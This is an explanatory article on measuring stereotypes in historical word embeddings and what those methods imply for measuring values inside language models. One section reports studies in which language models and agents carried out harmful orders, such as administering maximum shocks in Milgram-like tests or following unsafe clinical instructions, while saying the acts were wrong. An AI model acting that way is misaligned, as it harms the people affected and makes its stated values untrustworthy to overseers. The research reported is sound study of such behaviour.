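# What studies of stereotypes in historical word embeddings teach about measuring values inside language models

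## What are word embeddings, and what would count as a value inside a language model?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A computer learns the vector from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Engineers built embeddings for practical jobs such as search and translation, but since 2017 social scientists have also used them as a record of attitudes. They train a separate set of vectors on text from each decade, a series called diachronic embeddings, and check whether, for example, words for women are closer to words for housework in one decade than in the next.

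Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also turn words into vectors as they run. Researchers now apply nearly the same arithmetic to these internal vectors to study what values a model carries. Researchers began the historical studies several years earlier and learned something from them about which results agree with surveys and which come from quirks of the method. How much of this applies to language models depends on how similar the two kinds of vector are and on what we mean by a model's values.

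### From neighbouring words to vectors

Training works by predicting missing words. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) uses the fragment "please put the knife on the table". The program removes "knife" and tries to predict it from the words on either side. Every word's vector starts at a random position, and the program shifts these positions as it works through the text to make the right word more probable in each gap. "Fork" and "plate" fit many of the same gaps as "knife", so the three vectors move into the same region. Two words can end up close together even if no sentence contains both, as with synonyms, since a writer picks one or the other. The finished vectors usually have between 200 and 500 entries (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*).

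To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their products add up to 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the products cancel and the similarity is 0. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Words with opposite meanings can still have similar vectors, as "hot" and "cold" tend to, because they occur in the same sorts of sentence. Durrheim and colleagues describe the scale as running from opposite meaning through no relation to identical meaning, which oversimplifies the lower end.

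Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Researchers therefore average the vectors of some female words (woman, she, girl, wife) and subtract the average of some male words. This largely cancels what the two lists share, which is that they refer to people, and leaves a direction running from male to female. The chosen words are called seed words, and the direction is called a semantic axis. Several formulas turn a word's position relative to the seed words into an association score.

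The vectors pick up social associations because training does not separate a word's dictionary meaning from its reputation. The program is trained only to fill gaps in the text. If newspapers mostly write "she" near "nurse" and "he" near "engineer", gender helps to predict the missing word, and the vectors reflect it. Durrheim and colleagues trained an embedding on South African newspaper articles that mention foreigners. The twenty nearest neighbours of "foreigners" related to violence, xenophobia, citizenship and legal status, while "travel", "food" and "exotic" were absent. This pattern can arise even if no journalist wrote that foreigners are dangerous.

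Attitudes to authority leave similar traces. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study in which Stoltz and Taylor measured how close 239 State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2018 were to the ideas of a strict father and a nurturing parent. The early speeches were closer to the strict father, but this changed over the twentieth century, especially after 1950. Showing that Americans themselves had become less deferential would take other evidence, because the study covers only presidents' speeches.

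### How a language model's vectors differ

The embeddings described so far are static, meaning that each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with "bank", whose single vector has to combine the place that holds money and the side of a river. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists examples closer to the study of values, such as "bad" in the reply "Not too bad actually", or "idiot" in a report of a joke. Likewise, "obey" has the same static vector in "children should obey" and "I refuse to obey".

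A language model computes new vectors for each text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector using other tokens in the text. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields 640 hidden states. *Shrink the longest* (2025) reports that Kawin Ethayarajh studied three early language models in 2019 and found that static vectors could explain less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. The same study, which *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) also cites, found that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors than lower ones. A researcher who wants a vector for "obedience" must therefore choose a sentence, a token and a layer, and each choice can change the vector.

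The other big difference is post-training. A static embedding is finished once it has learned from its text, but a language model at that stage is only a base model, which predicts the next token and will continue any passage it receives. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply requests paired with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In preference optimisation, they supply pairs of responses with one marked as better, and train the model to favour the better kind. One version of preference optimisation, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, uses people's comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

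These steps can change the opinions a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Llama base model separately on two popular datasets, neither of them a collection of political opinions, and tracked its answers to questions about immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed the answers little.

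### Four things that people call a model's values

The claim that a language model "values obedience to authority" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One thing that could count as a value inside a language model is a representation of what the value means. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested for this using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They averaged a model's hidden states for short scenarios about authority and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, which gave them a value direction, the counterpart of the semantic axis. They then fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and checked whether the direction separated posts about authority from posts about social convention.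 It did in all seven base models, at whichever layer worked best, and authority was the most strongly encoded of the five foundations. However, some of the separations among the five were weak, as the paper's floor was 0.55 on a measure where chance gives 0.5. The models had learned from text alone, before any post-training, what authority looks like, but this doesn't show that they value it.

**Representing what some group of people thinks.** Models can also reproduce differences between countries in how far people defer to their superiors. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) had models answer a survey for various cultures, including questions about bosses and employees and about citizens and governments. The answers for democratic countries consistently showed less acceptance of unequal power, much as real surveys do. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*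 (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, including a group on duty, obedience and deference. Across all 101 questions, GPT-5.4's answers moved closest to those of real respondents when the prompt asked it to predict how someone from the country would answer. Asking it to answer as if it came from that country worked less than half as well, and even the predictions closed only about a fifth of the gap.

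This kind of content shows up inside models as well as in their answers. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to have similar hidden states for countries with similar World Values Survey results, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.52 in three models. A researcher looking for a model's own attitude to authority could easily find its representation of Jordanian or Canadian attitudes instead.

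**Being disposed to favour something in its own choices.** The standard test of obedience in people is Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Twenty-six of 40 continued to the end. When *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had a language model play the volunteers, 75 of 100 simulated people did the same, but the model was still describing people. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) gave the choice to the model itself. Each of eleven open models had twelve shock buttons, and an experimenter answered refusals with up to five increasingly insistent prompts. Over 2,640 runs, most models reached or came near the last button. In CTech's *The AI agents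 knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a similar result from an experiment that his team ran 80 times, in which 79% of AI agents went to the end. But when a model declined because it was an AI, the team told it to imagine being human, so the test is partly a request for role play. Descriptions of Milgram's study are also common in the text that models learn from.

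In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) presented 20 models with about ten million clinical choices between following an unsafe instruction and taking a safe option. When the instruction was an explicit command from a superior, with no safety reminder, the models made the harmful choice 16.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% under neutral wording. The conditions ranked the same way in both datasets, so the authority cue probably has some effect. But the rate was nearly as high without the cue, and most of the harm has more to do with following instructions in general, or with bad clinical judgement, than with respect for rank.

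A model's values could be what it says it favours, but what it says can differ from what it does. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's shock experiment, models expressed distress but carried on. Ben-Zion's agents, when asked afterwards, rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power in a scenario about health in Nigeria, then picked the action that expressed it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with generated dialogue in 4,941 scenarios and found that having the model reason first does not eliminate this mismatch.

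Some of the gap may come from how the test program handled refusals. Pihlakas and Dagohoy noticed that models often broke the required answer format when they refused. The program then discarded the refusal and repeated the prompt, and the model sometimes complied the second time.

### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists call a quality that nobody can observe directly a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which we can measure directly. Mathematical ability is a construct, and a pupil's test score is supposed to reflect it. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the thing it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for it, of which three matter most here.

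| Kind of validity | What it requires | For a school mathematics test | For a measure of a model's deference to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Agreement with other measures of the same thing | Pupils who do well also do well on other mathematics tests | Models that score high also defer more in a different test of deference |
| Discriminant | Independence from measures of different things | The score does not simply track reading speed | The score does not simply track willingness to follow any instruction |
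| Criterion | Ability to predict an outside outcome | The score predicts results in an engineering course | The score predicts which models will carry out a superior's unsafe order |

The hospital study shows why the middle row matters. Someone who saw only the 16.0% figure would think it measured deference to authority, but the neutral condition shows that it mostly doesn't.

Some theorists require more than correlations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets out a causal view, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A model may agree with the questionnaire item "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and an experience of time, and nobody has established that current models have either. Deference is an easier case because it can be defined without reference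 to feelings, as doing more of what a superior orders than of what an equal requests.

### Subjects that cannot simply be asked

Researchers can check a new measure of living people's attitudes by running a survey, but historians cannot ask the newspaper readers of 1910 what they thought of obedient children. They have only the surviving text, much of it written by the minority who got into print. An embedding trained on that text may reflect the attitudes of the public, or only those of journalists and novelists.

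A language model, by contrast, can fill in as many questionnaires as a researcher likes, but its answers may reflect training to answer in a certain way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on multiple-choice opinion questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied only the proportion of Democratic to Republican answers in the training data. When they tested the copies on reworded versions of the same questions, the Democratic share of the partisan answers ranged from 0.00 in one copy to 0.99 in another. Copies that answered directly also tended to lean further to one side than their training data did. On questions the training had not covered, the models still shifted in the same direction, though by less.

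We can learn a good deal about the fine-tuning data from these answers, but not whether the training changed only the model's survey answers or also what it would do with a real task. Researchers who study models have one advantage over historians here, because they can give a model the superior's order a thousand times and count how often it complies.

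## How are decades of text turned into a stereotype score?

Most historical studies follow roughly the same procedure. Researchers choose a body of text, called a corpus, split it into periods and train a separate embedding on each one. They then pick seed words for the groups they want to compare, calculate an association score in each embedding, plot the scores over time and estimate the uncertainty in the scores. Calculating a score takes only simple arithmetic, and researchers make most of their judgements in the earlier steps.

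### Choosing the text

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky built HistWords, a widely used set of ready-made historical embeddings, for *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016). They used six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese. The table lists the three English ones and a newspaper archive that other researchers have used.

| Corpus | Contents | Size | Years |
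|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, all English | Books of every genre | 850 billion words | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, English fiction | Fiction only | 75 billion words | 1800–1999 |
| Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) | A sample balanced by genre | 410 million words | 1810–2009 |
| New York Times Annotated Corpus | Newspaper articles | 1.8 million articles | 1988–2005 |

The Google collection covers about 6% of all books ever published, but its mix of books changes from decade to decade. Hamilton and colleagues looked for the words that had changed most over the twentieth century. Scientific terms dominated the list from the full English collection because the mix of books had changed, so the researchers used the fiction collection for that test. COHA avoids much of this problem because its compiler balanced the genres, but it is about 2,000 times smaller than the full English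 collection.

COHA's smaller size makes changes in meaning harder to detect. Hamilton and colleagues checked their embeddings against 28 known changes, such as the move of "broadcast" from scattering seed to transmitting radio. With the full Google collection, their word2vec embeddings showed the correct direction for every change, and 89% of the changes were statistically significant. With COHA, they showed the correct direction for 87.5%, and only half were significant. A flat line from COHA may therefore mean only that the corpus is too small to show a change.

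In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used nine HistWords embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. They label these COHA but describe the text as a combination of COHA and Google Books, whereas Hamilton and colleagues trained on the two separately. For more recent years, Garg and colleagues trained their own embeddings on three years of New York Times articles per data point. The data point for 2000 includes articles from 1999 to 2001, so coverage of an event in 2001 affects it.

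### Training an embedding for each period

Before training, Hamilton and colleagues lowercased all words and removed punctuation. They kept the 50,000 most common words in COHA, and left a word out of any period in which it appeared fewer than 100 times. For the Google collections, the limits were 100,000 words and 500 appearances. They counted two words as neighbours if they were at most four places apart.

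They compared three ways of making the vectors. The simplest is a large table, with a row for each word and a column for each word that might appear near it. Each entry records how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

entry(w, c) = max(0, log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ])

Here p(w, c) is the share of all neighbouring pairs that consist of word w and context word c, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares of each word separately. If "nurse" and "hospital" occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the entry is log 8, or about 2.1. Each row is a very long vector, so the second method compresses each row to 300 numbers with singular value decomposition, a standard technique.

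Word2vec, the third method, learns 300 numbers for each word directly. The version in HistWords, skip-gram, reverses the gap-filling task described earlier and predicts the neighbours from the word in the middle. It gives each word one vector as a middle word and another as a neighbour. Training adjusts these vectors until the dot product of one word's middle vector and another's neighbour vector is high for pairs that often occur together.

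Hamilton and colleagues started each decade's word2vec vectors from those of the decade before. Training adjusts the vectors of common words more often, so they can move further from this starting point. A rare word's vector may stay close to its old position just because the new decade's text rarely uses the word, which would make its associations look more stable than they were.

Some corpora are too small to train an embedding from scratch. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) compared American cities by first training a shared embedding on tweets from all of them. They then made a copy for each city and continued training it on 500,000 local tweets. The same approach could work for a decade with few surviving newspapers, although a copy trained on little text will tend to resemble the shared embedding.

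### Choosing the words

A study needs words for the groups and words for what those groups might be associated with. For gender, Garg and colleagues used pairs of nouns and pronouns such as "he" and "she". For ethnic groups, they used lists of 20 surnames. This worked for Asian, Hispanic and White Americans, but the lists for Black and White Americans were almost identical, so the researchers could not study Black Americans.

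The researchers put occupations and adjectives on the other side of the comparison. They left out job titles such as "fireman" and "mailman", which refer to a gender by definition. In the ethnic comparisons, they also dropped "smith", a common White surname, and "conductor", which can mean someone who works on a train or leads an orchestra. Since each vector stands for a single word, they had to shorten "chemical engineer" and "electrical engineer" to "engineer".

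This leaves researchers a lot of freedom, and one way to limit it is to borrow existing lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), took theirs from the published studies whose findings they wanted to reproduce. They dropped African American names that were too rare in the text, then removed the same number of European American names at random to keep the lists equal in length. Another way is to start with a pair of opposites and use the embedding to find more words. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, averaged each word with its ten nearest neighbours. This raised their average accuracy at telling positive words from negative ones from 78.2 to 80.6, where guessing would score 50, though the choice of the first pair still mattered a lot.

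### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure how readily people pair two categories. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words, for example. Caliskan and colleagues designed a counterpart for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT, which replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It begins with a score for a single word:

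s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here w is the vector of the word we are scoring, and A and B are two lists of attribute words. A positive score means that w is closer on average to the words in A than to those in B.

In a two-dimensional example, "man" is (1, 0) and "woman" is (0, 1). "Nurse" is (0.28, 0.96) in an early decade and (0.6, 0.8) in a later one. All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product. With "woman" as list A and "man" as list B, the early score is 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68. The later score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, so "nurse" is still closer to "woman", but by much less.

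The full test compares two lists of target words, X and Y:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In one of their tests, X was eight male names, Y was eight female names, A was career words and B was family words. The 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, lists the words, which include "John", "Amy", "salary" and "wedding". The effect size was 1.81, compared with 0.72 in an earlier online IAT with about 39,000 people. The IAT's effect size depends on how much people's reaction times vary, while WEAT's depends on how much the scores of the chosen words vary, so the embedding wasn't necessarily more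 than twice as biased as the people.

To see whether such a gap could easily arise by chance, the test ignores which names are male and female and splits the 16 names into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger S than the real one. (The paper's prose describes a shuffle of the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words.) For the career test the p-value was at most 0.001, which shows that the pattern depends on which names are in which list. The p-value doesn't measure how many writers shared the association, because the embedding merges all their writing into one set of vectors.

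The effect size, d, can also hide a historical trend. Suppose "engineer" mirrors "nurse" in the toy example and moves from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.8, 0.6), so its score goes from −0.68 to −0.20. The gap between the two words shrinks from 1.36 to 0.40, but their standard deviation also shrinks, from 0.68 to 0.20, so d is 2 in both decades. Two words are too few for a real test, but d also stays constant with longer lists if every score shrinks by the same proportion. A plot of d alone would show no change, so it makes sense for work on trends to plot the undivided difference too.

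A single value of d also does not show which list of names is responsible. The same d could result from male names being close to career words while female names are neutral, or from female names being close to family words while male names are neutral. Reporting the average score for each list separately would distinguish these cases.

### Relative norm distance

Garg and colleagues measure straight-line distance instead of angles. They scale every vector to length 1, average the seed vectors for each group, and calculate

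relative norm distance = sum over all m in M of ( ‖m − v₁‖ − ‖m − v₂‖ )

M is a list of neutral words, such as occupations, and m is the vector of one of them. v₁ and v₂ are the average vectors of the two groups, and ‖m − v₁‖ is the distance between m and v₁. If the first group is men and the second is women, a positive result means the occupations are closer to women. One sentence in the paper reverses the subtraction, which would flip the sign, but the formula and the graphs agree with each other.

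In the early decade of the toy example, "nurse" is 1.20 from "man" and 0.28 from "woman", a difference of 0.92. In the later decade, the distances are 0.89 and 0.63, a difference of 0.26. The sum of these differences grows as more occupations are added, so Garg and colleagues plot the average per word.

Distance and cosine contain the same information when both vectors have length 1, because

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

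The match is no longer exact once we average several seed words, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. If the female seed words are more scattered than the male ones, their average is shorter, and this alone changes its distance from every occupation. The effect seems to matter little in practice. Garg and colleagues calculated their scores both ways and found correlations above 0.95 between the two versions in most cases.

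### Projection onto a semantic axis

The third method uses the semantic axis introduced earlier. An and colleagues give the simplest version:

V = V⁺ − V⁻

score(w) = cos(w, V) = (w · V) / (‖w‖ ‖V‖)

V is the axis, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the average seed vectors at its two ends. A score of 1 means w points exactly along the axis towards the V⁺ end, and 0 means it points towards neither end.

In the toy example, the axis from "man" to "woman" is (−1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41. The early axis score for "nurse" is 0.68 / 1.41 = 0.48, and the later one is 0.20 / 1.41 = 0.14, where 0.68 and 0.20 are the WEAT scores from before. If all the word vectors have length 1, the axis score is always s(w, A, B) divided by the length of the axis.

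| Score for "nurse" | Early decade | Later decade |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference, as in WEAT | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Relative norm distance | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Position on the semantic axis | 0.48 | 0.14 |

All three scores fall by about 71% here because the seed words' vectors stay fixed. When those vectors move, the scores can change by different amounts. If writers begin to use "man" and "woman" in more similar ways, the two vectors get closer together and the axis gets shorter. The axis score for "nurse" would then rise even if its cosine difference stayed the same.

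An advantage of axes is that researchers can place the same word on several of them. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built axes from pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "rich" and "poor", and applied them to American text from the whole twentieth century. Durrheim and colleagues recount that Kozlowski's team also used an embedding of recent news, where they found opera and jazz nearer the rich end of a class axis and bluegrass and rap nearer the poor end. On a race axis, jazz and rap were on one side and opera and bluegrass on the other.

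### Lining up embeddings from different decades

Embeddings trained separately on two decades don't share the same coordinates, although the example so far has assumed they do by putting "man" at (1, 0) in both. Training starts from random positions, and the predictions depend only on dot products, which stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together. The rotated embedding therefore predicts the text exactly as well as the original. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) notes that even two runs on identical text could give every word the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates.

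Suppose the later embedding comes out a quarter turn anticlockwise from the early one. "Man" is now at (0, 1), "woman" at (−1, 0) and "nurse" at (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between "nurse" and "woman" is still 0.8, the cosine between "nurse" and "man" is still 0.6, and the difference is still 0.20. We can write any rotation or reflection as a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Then

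(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a · b

Rotating an embedding preserves all dot products, lengths and distances, so none of the three stereotype scores changes, provided every vector in the calculation comes from the same decade. A researcher can therefore calculate the 1910 score in the 1910 embedding and the 1990 score in the 1990 embedding, and plot them side by side without aligning the embeddings.

Following one word's vector over time, however, requires alignment. Without it, the cosine between the early "man" at (1, 0) and the later "man" at (0, 1) is 0, as if the word's two meanings were unrelated. For "nurse" the cosine is 0.35, but it would be 0.94 if the later space were not rotated by a quarter turn. Comparing the "nurse" of 1990 with the "woman" of 1910 without alignment would produce the same kind of error.

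Hamilton and colleagues solve this with a method called orthogonal Procrustes, which looks for the rotation that brings one decade's vectors as close as possible to the next decade's:

R = the Q that minimises ‖QW₁ − W₂‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

W₁ is a table with one column for each word's vector in the first decade, and W₂ is the same table for the second. The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of W₂W₁ᵀ.

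The condition QᵀQ = I rules out stretching, which would change the cosines between word vectors from the same decade and therefore the stereotype scores. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) derives the same condition from a different requirement, that the cloud of word vectors keep its total size.

*An Improved Historical Embedding without Alignment* (2019) notes that Procrustes works well only if most words keep their meaning. In the toy example, if we fit the rotation on "man" and "woman" alone, we remove the quarter turn and find that "nurse" has moved by 20.6 degrees. If we include "nurse" in the fit, the best compromise tilts everything by 6.8 degrees. "Nurse" then seems to have moved by only 13.8 degrees, and "man" and "woman" by 6.8 degrees, although neither moved. With tens of thousands of words, one word hardly affects the fit, but the rotation can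 remove part of a change that much of the vocabulary shares.

Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the rotation on selected words. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala across several centuries, uses 210 such words and reports how much mismatch remains after the rotation. Yao and colleagues instead proposed training the vectors for all periods together, with a penalty when a word's vector changes from one period to the next. Without a penalty the periods are unaligned, and with an enormous one every period gets the same vectors. The strength of the penalty therefore partly determines how much historical change the researcher finds.

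After alignment, 1 minus the cosine between a word's old and new vectors measures how far the word has moved. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) calls this the predominant way to detect changes in usage. Hamilton and colleagues used it to find the ten words that had moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged seven of the ten word2vec results to be real changes. "Wanting", for instance, had gone from meaning "lacking" to "wishing for". "Romance" was a false positive caused by advertisements on the covers of novels. A more basic limit for studying stereotypes is that the measure doesn't show which direction a word moved in. "Nurse" could move 20 degrees towards "man" or towards "robot", and we would need an association score to tell which.

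### Plotting the scores and estimating their uncertainty

With one score per decade, a century of text gives about ten points. To decide whether a series is rising or falling, Hamilton and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores with the order of the dates. They require at least five points. The correlation is 1 if the score rises every decade and −1 if it falls every decade. It doesn't measure the size of the change, so steady falls from 0.68 to 0.20 and from 0.68 to 0.67 both give −1. The graph is still needed to see how much the score changed.

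Garg and colleagues plot the average score of a list of occupations or adjectives, with a shaded band calculated by a method called the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws words at random from the list, allowing repeats, until it has a new list of the same length, then calculates the average again. After many draws, the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which words happened to be on the list. Suppose three occupations score 0.20, −0.10 and −0.40, with an average of −0.10. One draw might include the first twice and the second once, for an average of 0.10, while another might include the last twice and the second once, for an average of −0.30. With only three occupations, we couldn't be sure which gender they are closer to. The bands in Garg and colleagues' graphs are much narrower because their lists are longer.

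WEAT's shuffling can serve a similar purpose. For each decade, a researcher can plot the middle 95% of the shuffled values of S as a band around zero and check whether the real value lies outside it. This tests for a gap in each decade, but testing whether the gap changed between two decades would require an interval for the difference between the two gaps.

Both methods treat the embedding as fixed and vary only the words. But a second training run on the same text would give slightly different vectors, and a different sample of books could give very different ones. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* reduces the randomness of training by running word2vec 80 times for each period, aligning the 80 results and averaging them. For each city, Van Loon and colleagues trained five embeddings, each on a fresh sample of tweets, and averaged the five WEAT scores, which also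 reduces some of the variation from the choice of text. Studies that download the HistWords vectors have only one embedding per decade for each corpus and training method, so their error bars omit both sources of uncertainty.

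## What did the studies find about gender and ethnic groups?

In English books and newspapers, the link between gender and particular jobs and traits weakened during the twentieth century, mostly after the 1950s. The results for ethnic groups are less clear. The words that writers linked with each group kept changing, but the new words were often about as unflattering as the old ones.

### Jobs, careers and family

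Nobody surveyed the public about women engineers in 1920, but the US census counted them, so Garg and colleagues tested their scores against women's share of each occupation. They started with one embedding, trained on about 100 billion words of recent text from Google News, and compared its scores for 66 occupations with the 2015 workforce. The names of occupations with more women were closer to words for women. In a linear fit, women's share of an occupation explained about half of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499), and occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero.

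The fit was much weaker in two other modern embeddings. One, trained on web pages, gave an r² of 0.149, and the other, trained on Wikipedia and news agency reports, gave 0.105. Both were also made with a different training program, so it is hard to tell whether the text or the program caused the weaker fit.

In the historical embeddings, r² ranged from 0.12 for the 1990s to 0.29 for the 1930s. A single line for all nine decades fitted almost as well as a model with a separate adjustment for each decade (0.236 against 0.298). Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade, which would make it reasonable to compare scores over time. The average score moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations.

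In the historical embeddings, a negative score is poor evidence that writers thought of a job as men's work, because zero does not mean "neutral". On the fitted line, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women scores −0.038, on the male side, and even one with no men would score about −0.013. Real occupations scatter widely around the line, though, and "nurse" is closest to the female words in every decade.

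The score for an evenly split occupation also changed, from −0.031 in the 1930s to −0.049 in the 1950s and −0.028 in the 1990s. So occupations moved towards men by more than the census would predict, then moved back, and a graph that starts in the 1950s shows only the move back.

Scores that match the census well may reflect stereotypes or just employment. If most nurses are women, even an unprejudiced reporter will write "she" near "nurse" more often than "he". To separate the two, Garg and colleagues used ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who had judged how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. They had both a rating and a census figure for 44 occupations.

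| What predicts the Google News score | r² |
|---|---|
| Women's share of the occupation | 0.452 |
| Stereotype ratings | 0.655 |
| Both together | 0.669 |

Adding the census figure to the ratings hardly improves the prediction. In the joint regression, the ratings remain a strong predictor (p < 0.00001), while women's share is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.203). The researchers also removed the part of the scores and ratings that women's share predicts, then compared what was left. They report a correlation of 0.811, but their regression tables imply about 0.63. Either figure suggests that the embedding contains information about stereotypes that the census lacks.

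This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the scores measure stereotypes, but it comes from recent news and living raters. The census was the only outside check on the historical occupation scores, and some of the gaps between score and census have nothing to do with stereotypes. "Secretary" tops the list of occupations that were closer to words for men than the census would predict, probably because newspapers often mention secretaries of state and defence.

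*Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly four areas of life (career, family, science and the arts) were associated with each gender from 1800 onward. The researchers used the HistWords embeddings of Google Books, one for each of 20 decades. They represented each gender and each area with eight words, such as "physics" for science and "poetry" for the arts, taken from research with the Implicit Association Test. As in WEAT, they scored each area by the difference between its words' cosine similarity to the male words and to the female words.

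Words for career and science were closer to words for men, while words for family and the arts were closer to words for women. The average gap, ignoring direction, fell from 0.054 at the start of the period to 0.019 at the end. It narrowed in all four areas, but the trend for science was the weakest and was not statistically significant after correcting for the four tests. The science word list also includes "NASA", which can't have referred to the space agency before 1958.

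A gap can close from either side, so Jones and colleagues calculated the male and female similarities separately.

| Association | Average change per decade | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and career | +0.0016 | Yes |
| Men and career | −0.00005 | No |
| Men and family | +0.0021 | Yes |
| Women and family | +0.0006 | No |

Nearly all of the change in the career gap came from words for women moving closer to career words. Writers still linked women with family as much as before. Jones and colleagues relate this to what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild calls the second shift, in which women take on paid work and still do most of the housework. They had predicted that words for women would approach career words faster than words for men approached family words, but the data did not support this (p = 0.22).

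The researchers are cautious about what caused the trend. More women became scientists over those two centuries, and a neutral account of science would reflect that. The people writing books also changed. If newer authors held milder views, the average association would weaken even if no individual changed their mind. The researchers suggest labelling books by the author's gender and other characteristics to see whether the trend also appears within each group of authors.

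### Which traits became less gendered

Personality stereotypes are harder to check than employment because no census records them. Garg and colleagues used two surveys, published in 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly they associated adjectives with men or women. For 230 of these adjectives, they compared the ratings with the scores from the 1970s and 1990s embeddings. The relation was statistically significant but weak. The r² is at least 0.095 according to the main text, but 0.062 for the 1970s in a supplementary table. The ratings therefore account for less than a tenth of the variation in the scores, and the researchers call the match noisy.

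Because the measurements are so noisy, results for a long list of adjectives are more reliable than results for one. In 1910, the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". In 1990, they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional", but also "morbid" and "artificial". "Hysterical" was among the top five in the 1920s embedding and outside the top hundred in the 1990s one. Garg and colleagues connect this with the decline of hysteria as a diagnosis for women. They also warn against reading much into single words, because "hysterical" is still closer to women than "emotional" is in the Google News embedding.

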